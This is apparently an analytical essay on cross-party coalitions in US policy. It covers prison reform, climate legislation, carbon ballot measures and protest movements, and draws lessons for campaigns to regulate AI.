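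The reformers' breakthrough came in Texas. In 2005, the Republican speaker of the Texas House told Jerry Madden, the new chairman of the corrections committee, not to build more prisons. Madden and a Democratic senator, John Whitmire, got a bill to shorten probation through the legislature, but Governor Rick Perry vetoed it after prosecutors objected. By 2007, analysts expected at least 14,000 more inmates within five years. The legislature passed a revised bill and put about $240 million into drug treatment and other programmes, and Perry agreed. Texas had a budget surplus, so it could have afforded more prisons.

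Madden and Marc Levin of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, then separately toured other states to promote the Texas reforms. In 2010, the foundation launched Right on Crime, a campaign whose signatories included Norquist and Newt Gingrich, the former Republican speaker of the US House. Dagan and Teles's *The Social Construction of Policy Feedback* (2015) names six southern states that took up reform between 2007 and 2014. Republicans controlled both chambers of the legislature in all six and the governorship in five. The converts therefore changed the law mostly where their own party was already in charge, and seldom had to compromise with Democrats.

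Dagan and Teles doubt that campaigners can easily copy this success. Crime had been falling for years, so Republicans no longer needed the issue to win elections. Prison reform also fitted their growing hostility to government spending. Police and prosecutors often opposed it, but neither group had the standing in the party that oil companies or opponents of abortion have.

The sociologist Heather Schoenfeld raised some good objections when she reviewed Dagan and Teles's later book for Washington Monthly. They had mostly interviewed people who had already converted, which could bias their account. Her own research in Florida suggested that the new conservative view had spread unevenly. Money may also explain part of the change, because the Pew Charitable Trusts, a centrist foundation, paid for some of Nolan's and Levin's work and gave states free technical help.

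### What prison reform left out

The Pew programme, called justice reinvestment, began as a more radical idea. In 2003, the Open Society Institute proposed moving money from prisons into schools, clinics and parks in the neighbourhoods that most prisoners came from. Under Pew, most of the savings went to probation, drug treatment and similar services, which conservatives found easier to support. Conservative influence does not fully explain the change, because the first pilot project, in Connecticut, had already moved in this direction before Pew took over.

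By 2015, the Coalition for Public Safety had brought together the ACLU, the Koch brothers and others from left and right. In the Marshall Project's *Where Right Meets Left*, Bill Keller pointed out that the coalition would not take up the death penalty because it divided conservatives, and he expected it to avoid guns and say little about race. He worried that Congress would pass a neutered bill, "declare victory and move on to something else".

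The bill that became the First Step Act got weaker in some ways but stronger in others. The House passed an early version in May 2018, by 360 votes to 59, that dealt with prison conditions and early release but didn't change sentences. The ACLU and other civil rights groups opposed that version, and the left's refusal to support it led the Senate to add shorter sentences for some crimes. The ACLU thanked its coalition partners for that change.

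The sponsors made their concessions to the right in December. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Summary of Revised First Step Act* (2018), they addressed all five objections from law enforcement groups. They excluded fentanyl traffickers and some gun offenders from earning time off, and removed a clause that would have given judges more discretion. They also excluded people convicted of any of 18 other offences, from arson to female genital mutilation.

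The committee noted that many people on the bill's list of excluded offenders would have counted as medium or high risk, and so couldn't have used the credits anyway. The sponsors could therefore show a worried senator a long list of exclusions while giving up fewer releases than its length suggests. Still, The Washington Times (2018) expected the late changes to reduce releases.

The Senate passed the bill by 87 votes to 12 on 18 December. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justice bill supported by senators* (2018) reported that its supporters included the ACLU, the American Conservative Union, the Fraternal Order of Police and the National Association of Evangelicals. Before passing the bill, senators rejected three amendments from the Republicans Tom Cotton and John Kennedy. According to WGBH's *Senate Overwhelmingly Passes Criminal Justice Overhaul* (2018), the bill's supporters feared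 that any one of these amendments would have caused it to fail, so by then they had stopped making concessions.

The act cut the minimum sentence for certain repeat drug offenders from life to 25 years. It also let people sentenced under the old, harsher rules for crack cocaine ask for shorter terms, and let eligible low-risk prisoners earn up to 15 days of credit for every 30 days in a programme.

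The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Correctional Reform and the First Step Act of 2018* (2018) lists stronger proposals that Congress left out. One would have applied the new minimum sentences for repeat drug offenders to people already in prison. Without that change, someone given a mandatory life sentence in 2017 kept that sentence, even though a person convicted of the same crime two years later could get 25 years. Kamala Harris, then a senator, called the bill "a compromise of a compromise", according to HuffPost, but voted for it.

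The act also covers only federal prisons, which held about 186,000 people in 2017, roughly one in twelve of the 2.3 million Americans behind bars. Neither the act nor most of the state reforms did much about very long sentences for violent crime, which National Affairs' *Conservatives and Criminal Justice* identified as the hard part of reducing the prison population.

Enforcement has been poor too. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found late transfers in 70% of the cases it reviewed, according to NOTUS's *Bureau of Prisons Wastes Millions Holding Inmates It Could Transfer*. An agency can weaken a law by delaying its enforcement long after the sponsors have agreed on the text.

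### The climate bargain of 2009

The main American attempt at a climate law began in January 2007, when ten companies, including General Electric, Duke Energy and BP America, joined four environmental organisations to form the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP). The group called for a cap-and-trade law, under which the government limits total emissions, issues permits up to that limit and lets companies trade them.

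USCAP brought together many different interests but a much narrower range of ideologies. Its organisers hoped business support would bring Republican votes, which depended on Republicans taking their views on climate from companies like General Electric.

In January 2009, USCAP published a blueprint for cutting emissions to between 14% and 20% below their 2005 level by 2020. Under the plan, companies would get many of their permits free at first. The National Wildlife Federation left the partnership rather than endorse the blueprint. Two House Democrats, Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, used many of the blueprint's ideas in a bill.

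Their draft set a target of 20%, and the final bill lowered it to 17%. The government would initially have given away about 85% of the permits, although Barack Obama had campaigned on auctioning all of them. The bill would also have suspended state cap-and-trade programmes from 2012 to 2017 and limited the Environmental Protection Agency's power to regulate greenhouse gases under existing law. Greenpeace opposed it as too weak.

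The House passed the bill on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. Only eight Republicans voted for it, and 44 Democrats voted against. Much of the bargaining over targets and free permits had been with Democrats from places that depended on coal, oil or heavy industry. The bill's sponsors weakened it mostly to hold Democrats together, and the companies' support did little to attract Republicans.

In the Senate, the Democrat John Kerry and the independent Joe Lieberman worked on a version of the climate bill with the Republican Lindsey Graham. A county Republican party in Graham's home state, South Carolina, censured him in November 2009, partly for this work. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left USCAP in February 2010. Graham withdrew in April, complaining that Democratic leaders were putting immigration first, and in July the Democrats dropped the bill without a floor vote.

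### Skocpol's explanation and its critics

The best-known explanation of this failure is the political scientist Theda Skocpol's *Naming the Problem* (2013), which argued that environmental leaders had negotiated an elite bargain with executives but had too little organised support in the states to get it passed. The environmental leaders paid for advertisements and expected moderate Republicans to change their minds. But from about 2007, conservative media and advocacy groups had been turning Republican voters against climate action, and Republicans who cooperated risked losing primaries.

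Skocpol contrasted the climate bill with Obama's health care law, which passed in 2010. The health care law's supporters had built Health Care for America Now, a campaign with unions and local organisers in most states. For the next climate bill, she recommended auctioning the permits and sending the money to citizens as dividends, so that ordinary people would have something to defend.

The climate writer Joseph Romm replied that she blamed Obama too little. He thought the White House had put little effort into the bill, and that the Senate's 60-vote rule let a determined minority block it. A campaign with better local organisation would still have needed votes from senators whose states burned or mined a lot of coal.

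The comparison with health care is also unclear. Health reform had its own elite bargain. Drug companies agreed to about $80 billion in savings and then advertised in favour of the bill, so a deal with industry can't by itself explain why the climate bill failed. Health reform also promised insurance to millions of people, while the most obvious effect of a carbon price is higher fuel costs.

Dividends might not fix that. Canada returned most of the money from its consumer carbon charge to households, but many people still resented paying it, and the government scrapped it in 2025. I find Skocpol more convincing on the missing organisation than on the remedy. Her diagnosis also raises the awkward question of whether organisers could have saved the bill once Republican politicians feared their own voters.

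### Colson and Gingrich on the other side

Environmentalists looked for conservatives who would vouch for climate policy. In February 2006, a group of 86 evangelical leaders, including the pastor Rick Warren, launched the Evangelical Climate Initiative. They argued that climate change would hurt the poor most and asked for a federal law to cut emissions, for example through cap and trade.

The month before, 22 other evangelical leaders had asked the National Association of Evangelicals not to take a position on global warming. One of them was Charles Colson. His orthodoxy had made prison reform acceptable, and he was now using it to argue that evangelicals didn't agree about the climate. Opponents also attacked the initiative's funding because one donor, the Hewlett Foundation, supported abortion rights.

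Richard Cizik, the association's chief lobbyist, kept speaking about climate change. In 2007, James Dobson and other Christian conservatives suggested that he resign if he couldn't represent evangelicals' views, but the board stood by him. He resigned in December 2008, and the immediate cause was a radio interview in which he expressed support for same-sex civil unions. His case shows how quickly someone who vouches for a cause can lose his own side's trust by departing from its views on a different subject.

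Newt Gingrich went further than Colson and then retreated. In April 2008, he appeared with Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic speaker of the House, in an advertisement that called for action on climate change. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection paid for it. A year later, Gingrich testified against the Waxman-Markey bill. When he ran for president in 2011, his rivals used the advertisement against him, and he called it the "dumbest single thing" he had done in years.

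Gingrich kept supporting prison reform during the same period. He had come to the issue through Colson and Nolan, whom other conservatives admired, and could say that he was applying conservative principles to wasteful government. On climate, by contrast, he appeared with a prominent Democrat in an advertisement funded by another prominent Democrat's organisation. His party also included fossil fuel companies that had a lot to lose from a cap on emissions, while no comparable group stood to lose from shorter sentences.

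### Two carbon ballots in Washington State

Washington State's voters later rejected two carbon charges, one written to attract conservatives and the other written by a broad coalition on the left.

| | Initiative 732 (2016) | Initiative 1631 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Charge per tonne of carbon dioxide | $15 in 2017 and $25 in 2018, then up 3.5% a year plus inflation, to a maximum of $100 | $15 in 2020, then up $2 a year plus inflation |
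| Use of the money | Lower sales tax, rebates for low-income workers, lower taxes on manufacturers | Clean energy, forests and water, help for affected communities |
| Supporters | Economists, Audubon Washington, some Republican legislators | Unions, tribes, environmental groups, groups representing people of colour, Bill Gates |
| Opponents | Business groups, the state's union federation, the state Democratic Party, Governor Jay Inslee | Oil companies, business groups, most Republicans |
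| Result | 41% in favour | 43% in favour |

The economist Yoram Bauman, who founded the campaign for the 2016 measure, wanted a tax that wouldn't make the government bigger. Left-wing groups complained that the measure's drafters hadn't properly consulted the communities most affected by pollution, and unions wanted the revenue spent on clean energy jobs. The Sierra Club declined to support the measure.

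The charges were similar. Before inflation, the 2016 measure's would have reached about $38 by 2030 and the 2018 measure's $35. Though a left-wing coalition wrote it, the 2018 measure was slightly less strict, because it also exempted some energy-intensive industries and a coal plant that was due to close.

We can't tell from the results which strategy was better, because oil companies and their allies spent about $31 million against the 2018 measure, far more than opponents had spent in 2016. The economists Soren Anderson, Ioana Marinescu and Boris Shor compared voting in small areas in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* They found that conservatives preferred the 2016 measure and liberals the 2018 one, but ideology explained about 90% of the variation in votes between areas. Bauman's design gained some support on the right, but much less than it lost on the left.

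In 2021, Democrats in the state legislature passed a cap-and-trade law, even though voters had twice rejected a carbon charge. The law raised more than $2 billion in its first two years, part of which paid for local services such as free public transport for young people. In 2024, opponents put its repeal on the ballot, and 62% of voters chose to keep it.

### The one-party route and what survived it

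Congressional Democrats also stopped waiting for Republican converts. In August 2022 they passed the Inflation Reduction Act through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The Senate vote was 51 to 50, with Vice President Harris breaking the tie, and no Republican in either chamber voted for the bill. It included roughly $370 billion for energy and climate, mostly as tax credits and other subsidies. It was the largest climate law in American history, but even without Republicans it was a compromise, because Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia could have blocked it alone.

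Companies announced much of their new investment in Republican districts, and supporters hoped this would protect the law. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the energy credits. In July, nearly all of them voted for a budget law that sharply cut those credits. The new law ended the credit for buying electric cars that September and the one for home solar panels at the end of the year. To qualify for the main credits, new wind and solar farms had to start construction by July 2026 or begin operating by the end of 2027.

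When Republicans made cuts, they largely kept the credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and carbon capture, which had more support in their own party. The cuts therefore depended on who valued each credit as well as who had voted for it in 2022.

The First Step Act has so far survived a much less friendly period. *Criminal Justice Reform Didn't End — It Decentralized* (Ofer, 2026) described a sharp punitive turn in federal policy, and Republicans campaigned on crime again before the 2026 midterms. *Career criminals roaming free is even a problem in deep-red Texas* (Faria, 2026) called for a national movement to undo the past decade's reforms. Yet federal officials recently changed their rules in a way that brings the act closer to its original intent, according to *First Step Act implementation tweaks get closer to the law's intent* (Eren and Dershowitz, 2026). State legislatures,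 some run by Republicans and some by Democrats, passed 425 reform laws in 2026, according to *State-Level Criminal Justice Progress in 2026* (Vera Institute of Justice), although there were also significant rollbacks.

### Does breadth buy durability at the price of strength?

Comparing two federal laws suggests that broad support helps a law last. The First Step Act had broad support, did relatively little and lasted, while the Inflation Reduction Act had narrow support, did a lot and lost much of its force within three years. But Donald Trump signed the First Step Act, which makes it harder for his party to attack. Opponents also have less reason to repeal a law that does little, so the act's modest scope may have protected it as much as its broad support did.

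Other laws don't fit the pattern. Obama's health care law passed without a Republican vote and survived a 2017 repeal attempt that would have left millions of people without insurance. Washington State's cap-and-trade law survived a public vote. In 1990, large majorities of both parties strengthened the Clean Air Act and created a trading system that greatly reduced acid rain, so a law with broad support can also be strong and durable. Perhaps a law needs many supporters when someone tries to repeal it, but they don't have to be the people who passed it.

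A law's durability matters less the sooner the danger arrives. Suppose a broad AI law would prevent 10 serious accidents a year and has a 5% chance of repeal at the end of each year, while a narrow law would prevent 40 a year but has a 25% chance of repeal. If the danger never ends, the broad law prevents an average of 200 accidents (10 / 0.05) and the narrow one 160 (40 / 0.25). But over the first five years, the narrow law prevents an average of about 122 and the broad one about 45, and the broad law takes more than 30 years to catch up.

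Someone who expects superintelligence within five years should care much more about how strong a law is than how long it will last, provided the strong law can pass. Someone who mainly worries about chatbots' effects on children, a problem that could last for generations, has more reason to wait for a broad majority. Members of the same coalition could reasonably disagree about this tradeoff even if they want the same rules.

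### When converts changed policy

The conservatives who changed prison policy started early. Colson founded his ministry 42 years before the First Step Act, when the cause was unpopular, so nobody could accuse him of following a trend. AI campaigners who expect dangerous systems soon don't have that long. But Colson had to change a position his party had held for decades, whereas Republicans are still divided over AI.

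The converts also had their own reasons. Colson believed in redemption and Norquist in smaller government, and neither had to accept the left's view that mass imprisonment was a product of racism. But these reasons influenced what the reforms contained, and supporters' reasons influence a bill even when a joint statement leaves them out. People who object to prisons because they are expensive are unlikely to spend the savings on poor neighbourhoods. Similarly, conservatives who support AI rules to protect children may be strict about companion chatbots and uninterested in tests for bioweapons.

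Dagan and Teles thought their model would work best for limits on government, such as restrictions on surveillance, and probably not for problems like global warming that require more regulation. Most AI safety bills would also add regulation, so the model may not work for them, although the Humans First letter shows that some conservatives want strict government controls on AI.

Converts most need protection from punishment by their own party. Texas Republicans could support prison reform without fearing a well-funded primary challenge from the prison industry. Bob Inglis called for climate action and then lost his seat, with only 29% in his primary runoff, although he had also angered voters by supporting the 2008 bank bailout. The 21 House Republicans who defended the energy credits could sign a letter at little risk, but voting against their president's main bill was riskier. A Republican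 who votes for strict AI rules may face a similar risk from Leading the Future, the fund that wants lighter regulation. A group of trusted conservatives with their own money, who promised to campaign in the primary, would help that politician more than a thousand more signatures on an open letter.

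## How diverse coalitions hold together or split

Campaigners who promise to defend a politician in a primary have to stay together until then, so it matters how long a diverse coalition can last. Members of a working coalition have to keep deciding whether the alliance is worth the trouble, unlike people who only signed a list.

In *Social movement coalitions*, Van Dyke and Amos (2017) review sociological research on why some members stay in coalitions. Most of the movements they cover are on the left, and they note that few researchers have studied coalitions on the right. Their findings may therefore apply better to Bernie Sanders's allies than to Steve Bannon's.

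### What keeps partners together

Groups tend to ally with people they already know. Past collaborations and the contacts of five activists explained which American organisations joined Win Without War, a coalition formed to oppose the war in Iraq. Old ties also help after a coalition forms, because partners who know each other can predict what will cause offence and deal with conflicts as they arise.

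A shared threat can bring together groups that would otherwise stay apart. Staggenborg (1986), in *Coalition Work in the Pro-Choice Movement*, found that American abortion rights groups joined forces when they faced a threat, such as cuts to public funding for abortions, or saw a chance to win. This was partly because donors give more when a victory or defeat looks close, which makes groups worry less about losing supporters to their partners. According to *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict*, the abortion rights movement survived because it kept having to respond to its opponents.

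But Whittier, in *Rethinking Coalitions*, cites a comparison of many case studies in which even a shared threat failed to unite groups with strongly opposed ideologies. On that evidence, fear of superintelligence won't be enough to keep Bannon and Sanders in a close working coalition.

It also helps if each partner has its own job. Van Dyke and Amos describe a comparison of 14 protest events in which more people came when one organisation planned the event and the others concentrated on recruiting. In another case, an alliance of unions and community groups lasted partly because the community groups let the unions speak for workers. An AI coalition could let engineers lead on model tests, and parents and churches lead on companion chatbots, although somebody would still have to decide which demand to give up first in a negotiation.

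Groups can campaign together without sharing the same reasons. In the late nineteenth century, three American organisations campaigned together for clean food. The Farmers' Alliance feared big business in the East, the Woman's Christian Temperance Union thought impure food led people to drink, and the National Consumers' League thought women should protect their households. Van Dyke and Amos conclude that a loose alliance can tolerate such differences, but partners who meet and plan events together need more in common.

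Partners may also stop tolerating disagreement about other subjects. Feminists for Life, which opposes abortion, once worked with the National Organization for Women on equal rights and domestic violence. After *Roe v. Wade* made abortion a central issue for feminists, Feminists for Life had more and more trouble finding partners, though its position hadn't changed.

Political parties add to this pressure. In *Counterproductive interest group polarization*, political scientist Jesse Crosson told Grossmann (2025) that since the 1990s interest groups have increasingly taken positions outside their own field to show loyalty to a party. He had heard of party leaders threatening to neglect a group's main issue if it kept helping the other side, but said this is hard to test at scale. As a result of this pressure, cross-party coalitions have become harder to build. But Crosson and his colleagues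 find that those that form are as effective as ever, perhaps because lawmakers know how unusual they are.

Groups in a coalition may also hide an alliance that would anger their own supporters. Crosson gave the example of the National Rifle Association working with Defenders of Wildlife to preserve land in the West. He doubted the association would want its members to know about it.

Groups can also change what they emphasise to win the support of richer partners. The Ogoni people of Nigeria played down their main goal, indigenous rights and autonomy, and stressed pollution and economic exploitation to gain the backing of groups such as Greenpeace. That comes close to watering down their demands, and any small organisation that depends on a wealthy AI safety donor could be tempted to do the same.

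### The antiwar movement after Democrats won

Dislike of the party in power can also hold a coalition together, but only until that party loses. Heaney and Rojas (2011) studied the American movement against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan in *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention*. They collected 5,398 surveys from demonstrators at 27 protests between January 2007 and December 2009, mostly in four large cities, and interviewed 40 of the movement's leaders.

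The largest of these protests drew more than 100,000 people in January 2007, but by October 2009 protests drew only hundreds. Democrats fell from 37% of demonstrators in January 2009, the month Barack Obama took office, to 19% that November, according to a University of Michigan press release, *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011). Over the same months, the share who belonged to third parties rose from 16% to 34%. The broadest antiwar coalition collapsed, and smaller, more radical coalitions replaced it.

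The wars continued under Obama, who kept troops in Iraq and sent more to Afghanistan. Heaney and Rojas concluded that many Democrats had been protesting against Republicans as much as against war. Their surveys support this, since Democrats with stronger anti-Republican attitudes were more likely to attend protests. According to ZNetwork's *It's the Blind Partisanship*, the leaders stopped organising days for lobbying Congress after Democrats won control of it in 2006, even though that was when they had the best chance of being heard.

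More recent research supports the idea that partisan dislike leads people to protest. The political scientist Seth Warner analysed surveys of more than 14,000 Americans from 2014 to 2021, covering Black Lives Matter, climate and Tea Party protests. People who rated the opposing party more negatively were much more likely to protest in the following years.

A commenter on Econlib (2011) noticed a weakness in the antiwar story, which a simple calculation illustrates. If half of the 100,000 people at the January 2007 protest were Democrats, and a fifth of the roughly 500 at a typical protest in late 2009 were, then the number of Democrats fell from 50,000 to 100 (99.8%). The number of other people fell from 50,000 to 400 (99.2%). Partisanship explains why Democrats left faster, but it can't directly explain why nearly everybody else left too.

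Losing Democratic organisers and donors may have made it harder to mobilise other protesters. Some people may also have stayed at home because Obama had set a date for leaving Iraq, in which case they were responding to policy.

A quarrel between organisers seems to do less damage. Heaney and Rojas (2008), in *Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement*, studied the split between the movement's two largest coalitions. Ties between the former partners weakened, but groups that stayed out of the dispute could act as go-betweens, which limited the harm.

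Good Authority's *What happened to the antiwar movement*, a review of Heaney and Rojas's later book, suggests that movements can benefit from being close to parties. Of the three movements in the book, the Tea Party was the closest to a party and achieved the most, while Occupy Wall Street was the most distant from electoral politics. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since a movement for lower taxes can easily find rich donors.

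Bannon's followers are now in roughly the position of antiwar Democrats in 2009. Their party holds the White House, and in September 2026 the president called fears of AI catastrophe a hoax. Bannon spoke at a rally for AI safeguards the next day, so at least one leader was still active. Nobody appears to have surveyed his followers the way Heaney and Rojas surveyed demonstrators. Sanders's supporters may be in a similar position if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028.

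### Does a militant wing hurt the moderates?

When a broad coalition collapses, the people who remain are often the most radical. Researchers call a movement's radicals its "radical flank" and disagree about whether they make moderates look reasonable by comparison or discredit the whole movement.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate one, whose description was the same for everyone. The first group's tactics were either peaceful or extreme, and its aims were either modest or sweeping. In the climate experiment, for example, the first group either held marches or damaged fossil fuel companies' property. It wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15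 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year.

The militants' extreme tactics raised support for the moderates by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments, enough to move a typical participant from the middle of the sample to about the 56th percentile. In the animal rights experiment, the militants lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained.

Sweeping aims had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. If this carries over to AI, a group that demands a permanent ban will neither make mandatory testing look much more moderate nor discredit it.

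Other experiments had less encouraging results. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three in which extreme tactics reduced support for the cause itself, whereas Simpson and colleagues found no harm to the wider cause. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, ran two more, with 485 people in Britain and 455 in the United States. The militants increased support for the moderates in the British experiment, but in the American one they mainly lost support themselves.

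In November 2022, the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the motorway around London. Surveys of 1,415 people before and after the protest suggest that those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate climate group.

Simpson and colleagues admit that their design favoured a contrast, because people read about the two groups in quick succession. Nobody in the experiments tried to persuade participants that the groups were the same, whereas opponents of AI safety are already trying to blur that distinction. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, an OpenAI executive blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Moderates are more likely to benefit from the contrast if they keep a visible distance from militants,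 which is hard when both sign the same statement.

### What the AI coalition disagrees about

Militancy hasn't been the main source of tension among AI campaigners so far. At the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026, Sanders called Donald Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing". Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) reported in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* that Bannon took the stage right afterwards and praised Sanders for "a great job of summarizing the risk". Bannon acknowledged that they had quite different opinions of the president and said they were trying to rise above partisanship.

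They also disagreed about how to get safeguards. Sanders wants Congress to act. A week later, he and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Bannon wants an executive order from Trump because he thinks legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while".

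An executive order needs only the president's agreement, but the next president can revoke it, and it can't create a new department. A law could do much more but is harder to pass. Trump could order tests now and Congress could write them into law later, but the two routes call for opposite ways of treating the president. Sanders may energise Democrats by ridiculing Trump, but he also makes it harder for Bannon to persuade Trump to sign anything.

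The members' priorities also differ. Unions stress jobs, churches stress family, and safety researchers stress loss of control. The assembly held sessions on children who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, on bias against women and on automated weapons. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the safety movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears. The public ranks extinction below job losses and damage to relationships, according to research the newspaper cites from the Seismic Foundation, an AI safety group.

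This variety helps attract people, but the coalition could shrink as soon as Congress gives one group what it wants. If a law on companion chatbots passed, churches would have less reason to lobby for tests of whether models can escape human control. Members could promise to keep working for each other's demands after their own are met, but such a promise would be hard to enforce.

Data centres are a more immediate problem. WHYY's *In a divided America, the left and right unite* (2026) reported that left-leaning environmentalists and conservative farmers have united against them. But they have split unions, because construction workers build data centres while many white-collar workers oppose them, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026).

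The left-wing populists build popular pressure mainly by calling for a moratorium on new data centres. Gage reports in *AI Factions* that some of them think this is the wrong fight to attach to AI regulation. A group can support model tests without taking a position on data centres, so the coalition can survive this disagreement unless supporting a moratorium becomes a condition of membership. *Jacobin* suggested a more ambitious solution, in which construction unions would use their bargaining power to demand safety and job protection from the AI companies.

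Members also disagree about how far to trust those companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies". Two of the movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) wants humanists to lead instead.

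The suspicion also comes from the right. Nicastro (2026) reported in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* that Trump's allies were blaming effective altruists for nearly all scepticism about AI. A church or union that accepts money from these donors may therefore have to defend itself against critics on both sides.

### Would partisan champions drive the other party away?

Donors also have to decide whether to fund partisan organisations at all. Those who fear polarisation reason roughly as follows:

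1. Many voters and politicians judge an issue by who supports it.
2. If Democrats become the best-known champions of AI safety, Republicans will turn against it.
3. Strict AI rules can't become law without some Republicans.
4. Donors should therefore avoid partisan groups, or at least keep them in the background.

Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes about AI, disagrees. Lovely (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, makes nearly the opposite argument:

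1. Aggressive regulation of AI companies is popular, and people now care about it.
2. When partisans take up a popular issue, they look better and the issue doesn't look worse.
3. Trump will act only under heavy pressure, and many of the largest audiences are partisan.
4. Donors should therefore fund partisan groups, on the right as well as the left.

The first premise of the fearful side has some support, including the limited backlash against Democratic leaders in Bolsen and colleagues' climate experiment. Events so far give less support to the second premise. Trump called AI risk a hoax after the head of Anthropic asked for a slowdown and Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. None of them is a Democratic politician, so keeping Democrats out of sight would not have prevented the outburst. Not all Republicans followed Trump. The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said guardrails might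 "potentially" be necessary, though he rejected a moratorium.

Political spending may divide the parties over AI safety even if no partisan figure champions the issue. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit that works on AI and civil rights, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that spending by the opposing AI camps had polarised the field. She said policymakers now see AI safety as something to either embrace or resist.

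Lovely's first premise is also fairly well supported. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined AI with data centres, so some of those voters may be angry about their electricity bills and not care about rogue models. A ban on superintelligence could also be less popular than regulation in general.

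His second premise rests on a handful of examples. Trump backed down on tariffs and on his deployment of federal agents in Minneapolis, both unpopular policies that Democrats had fiercely attacked. Republican criticism of how Joe Biden handled the border didn't make him want a looser border. When Sanders opposed Flock cameras, which record number plates, many right-wing social media users agreed with him while insulting him.

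These examples show that partisan criticism doesn't always backfire, but Lovely doesn't count the times when presidents ignored it. In the tariff example, investors may have mattered more than Democrats, since Trump paused his highest tariffs in April 2025 after a bond market sell-off. Investors would probably push him away from regulating AI, and Lovely expects it to be very difficult to get Trump to do something he thinks will hurt the stock market.

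Gun control fits Lovely's argument less well. Background checks for all gun buyers stayed popular despite their association with Democrats, as Lovely would predict, and polls in 2013 found that about nine in ten Americans supported them. But only four Republican senators voted for a bill to expand the checks that year, and it failed.

Crosson's research points to a similar gap between voters and organisations. As an issue becomes tied to one party, groups that work on it face more pressure to show loyalty to that party. His example is the environment, where traditional conservationists want to work with Republican hunters and anglers but find it increasingly difficult. A conservative church network might similarly hesitate to campaign for AI rules once they are seen as a Democratic cause, even if Republican voters still want those rules.

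Lovely is probably right about voters and too optimistic about politicians and the groups around them. His proposal to fund both sides partly addresses this problem, because it would give Republicans champions of their own. He thinks groups rarely refuse money just because the donor also funds their opponents, except perhaps when the donor is as famous a partisan as George Soros or Charles Koch. He may be right, but the money can still hurt the people who take it, as happened when critics attacked the Evangelical Climate Initiative over its funding.

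### One joint list or two separate letters?

Left and right could also campaign for the same rule separately. Whittier uses the term "collaborative adversarial movements" for movements that share a goal but oppose each other on most other issues. Her main example is the American campaign against pornography in the 1980s.

In 1983, the feminists Catharine MacKinnon and Andrea Dworkin drafted a city ordinance that treated pornography as a violation of women's civil rights and let women sue over it. The main conservative organisations stayed out of the Minneapolis campaign for it, which feminists ran, and local feminist groups stayed out of the one conservatives ran in Indianapolis. MacKinnon helped with the wording in Indianapolis, but so discreetly that some council members took her for a conservative. Beulah Coughenour, the antifeminist Republican who sponsored the ordinance there, still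 thought working with radical feminists was "very dangerous".

The two camps got a demanding ordinance through two very different councils without compromising on their principles. The mayor of Minneapolis then vetoed one council's version, and the courts struck down the other.

The alliance worked much less well in Washington. After the court defeat, conservatives went back to obscenity and zoning laws, which the feminists opposed. Between 1981 and 1991, congressional committees heard 13 witnesses from each camp, but 12 of the conservatives and only four of the feminists represented organisations. For a few years, conservatives borrowed the argument that pornography harms women, then largely returned to their own concerns about family and morality. Conservatives also had stronger allies in government, so policy moved closer to what they wanted. Whittier thinks such campaigns are probably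 less effective than real coalitions, because nobody coordinates them and the partners often pursue conflicting aims.

For AI, the choice might look like this:

| | One joint list | Separate letters with the same demand |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a neutral reader | Opponents visibly agree | Equally good, but only if the reader sees both |
| Number of signatures | Some people won't appear beside opponents | Probably more from each camp |
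| Reasons | Left out or kept general | Each camp can give its own |
| Price at home | High | Lower, unless secret cooperation comes out |
| Main risk | Opponents attack everyone for the least popular name | The demands drift apart, and the stronger camp settles alone |

Suppose organisers approach 100 pastors and 100 union officials. Sixty of the pastors would sign a conservative letter, but only 30 would sign beside Sanders. Seventy of the officials would sign a left-wing letter, but only 50 would sign beside Bannon. Two separate letters would get 130 signatures in total, while a joint letter would get 80. Each of those 80 signatures might be more convincing, though, because it is harder to sign beside a political opponent.

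AI campaigners have not really tried the second option. Humans First, the conservative group, asked Trump for mandatory tests before deployment, while Sanders and Casar asked Congress for a ban on superintelligence. A senator who read both requests would learn that the left and right are worried about AI, but not which rule both sides want.

Letters from two camps would work better if they shared an identical paragraph stating who must do what, by when and with what penalty. Each camp could write its own introduction, and both could agree in advance not to accept a weaker rule without consulting the other. The camps should also disclose that they wrote the paragraph together. If a journalist discovered that one donor had secretly paid for both letters, readers would have reason to doubt that the two sides had reached the same conclusion independently.

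## What has followed from broad AI coalitions in law and policy

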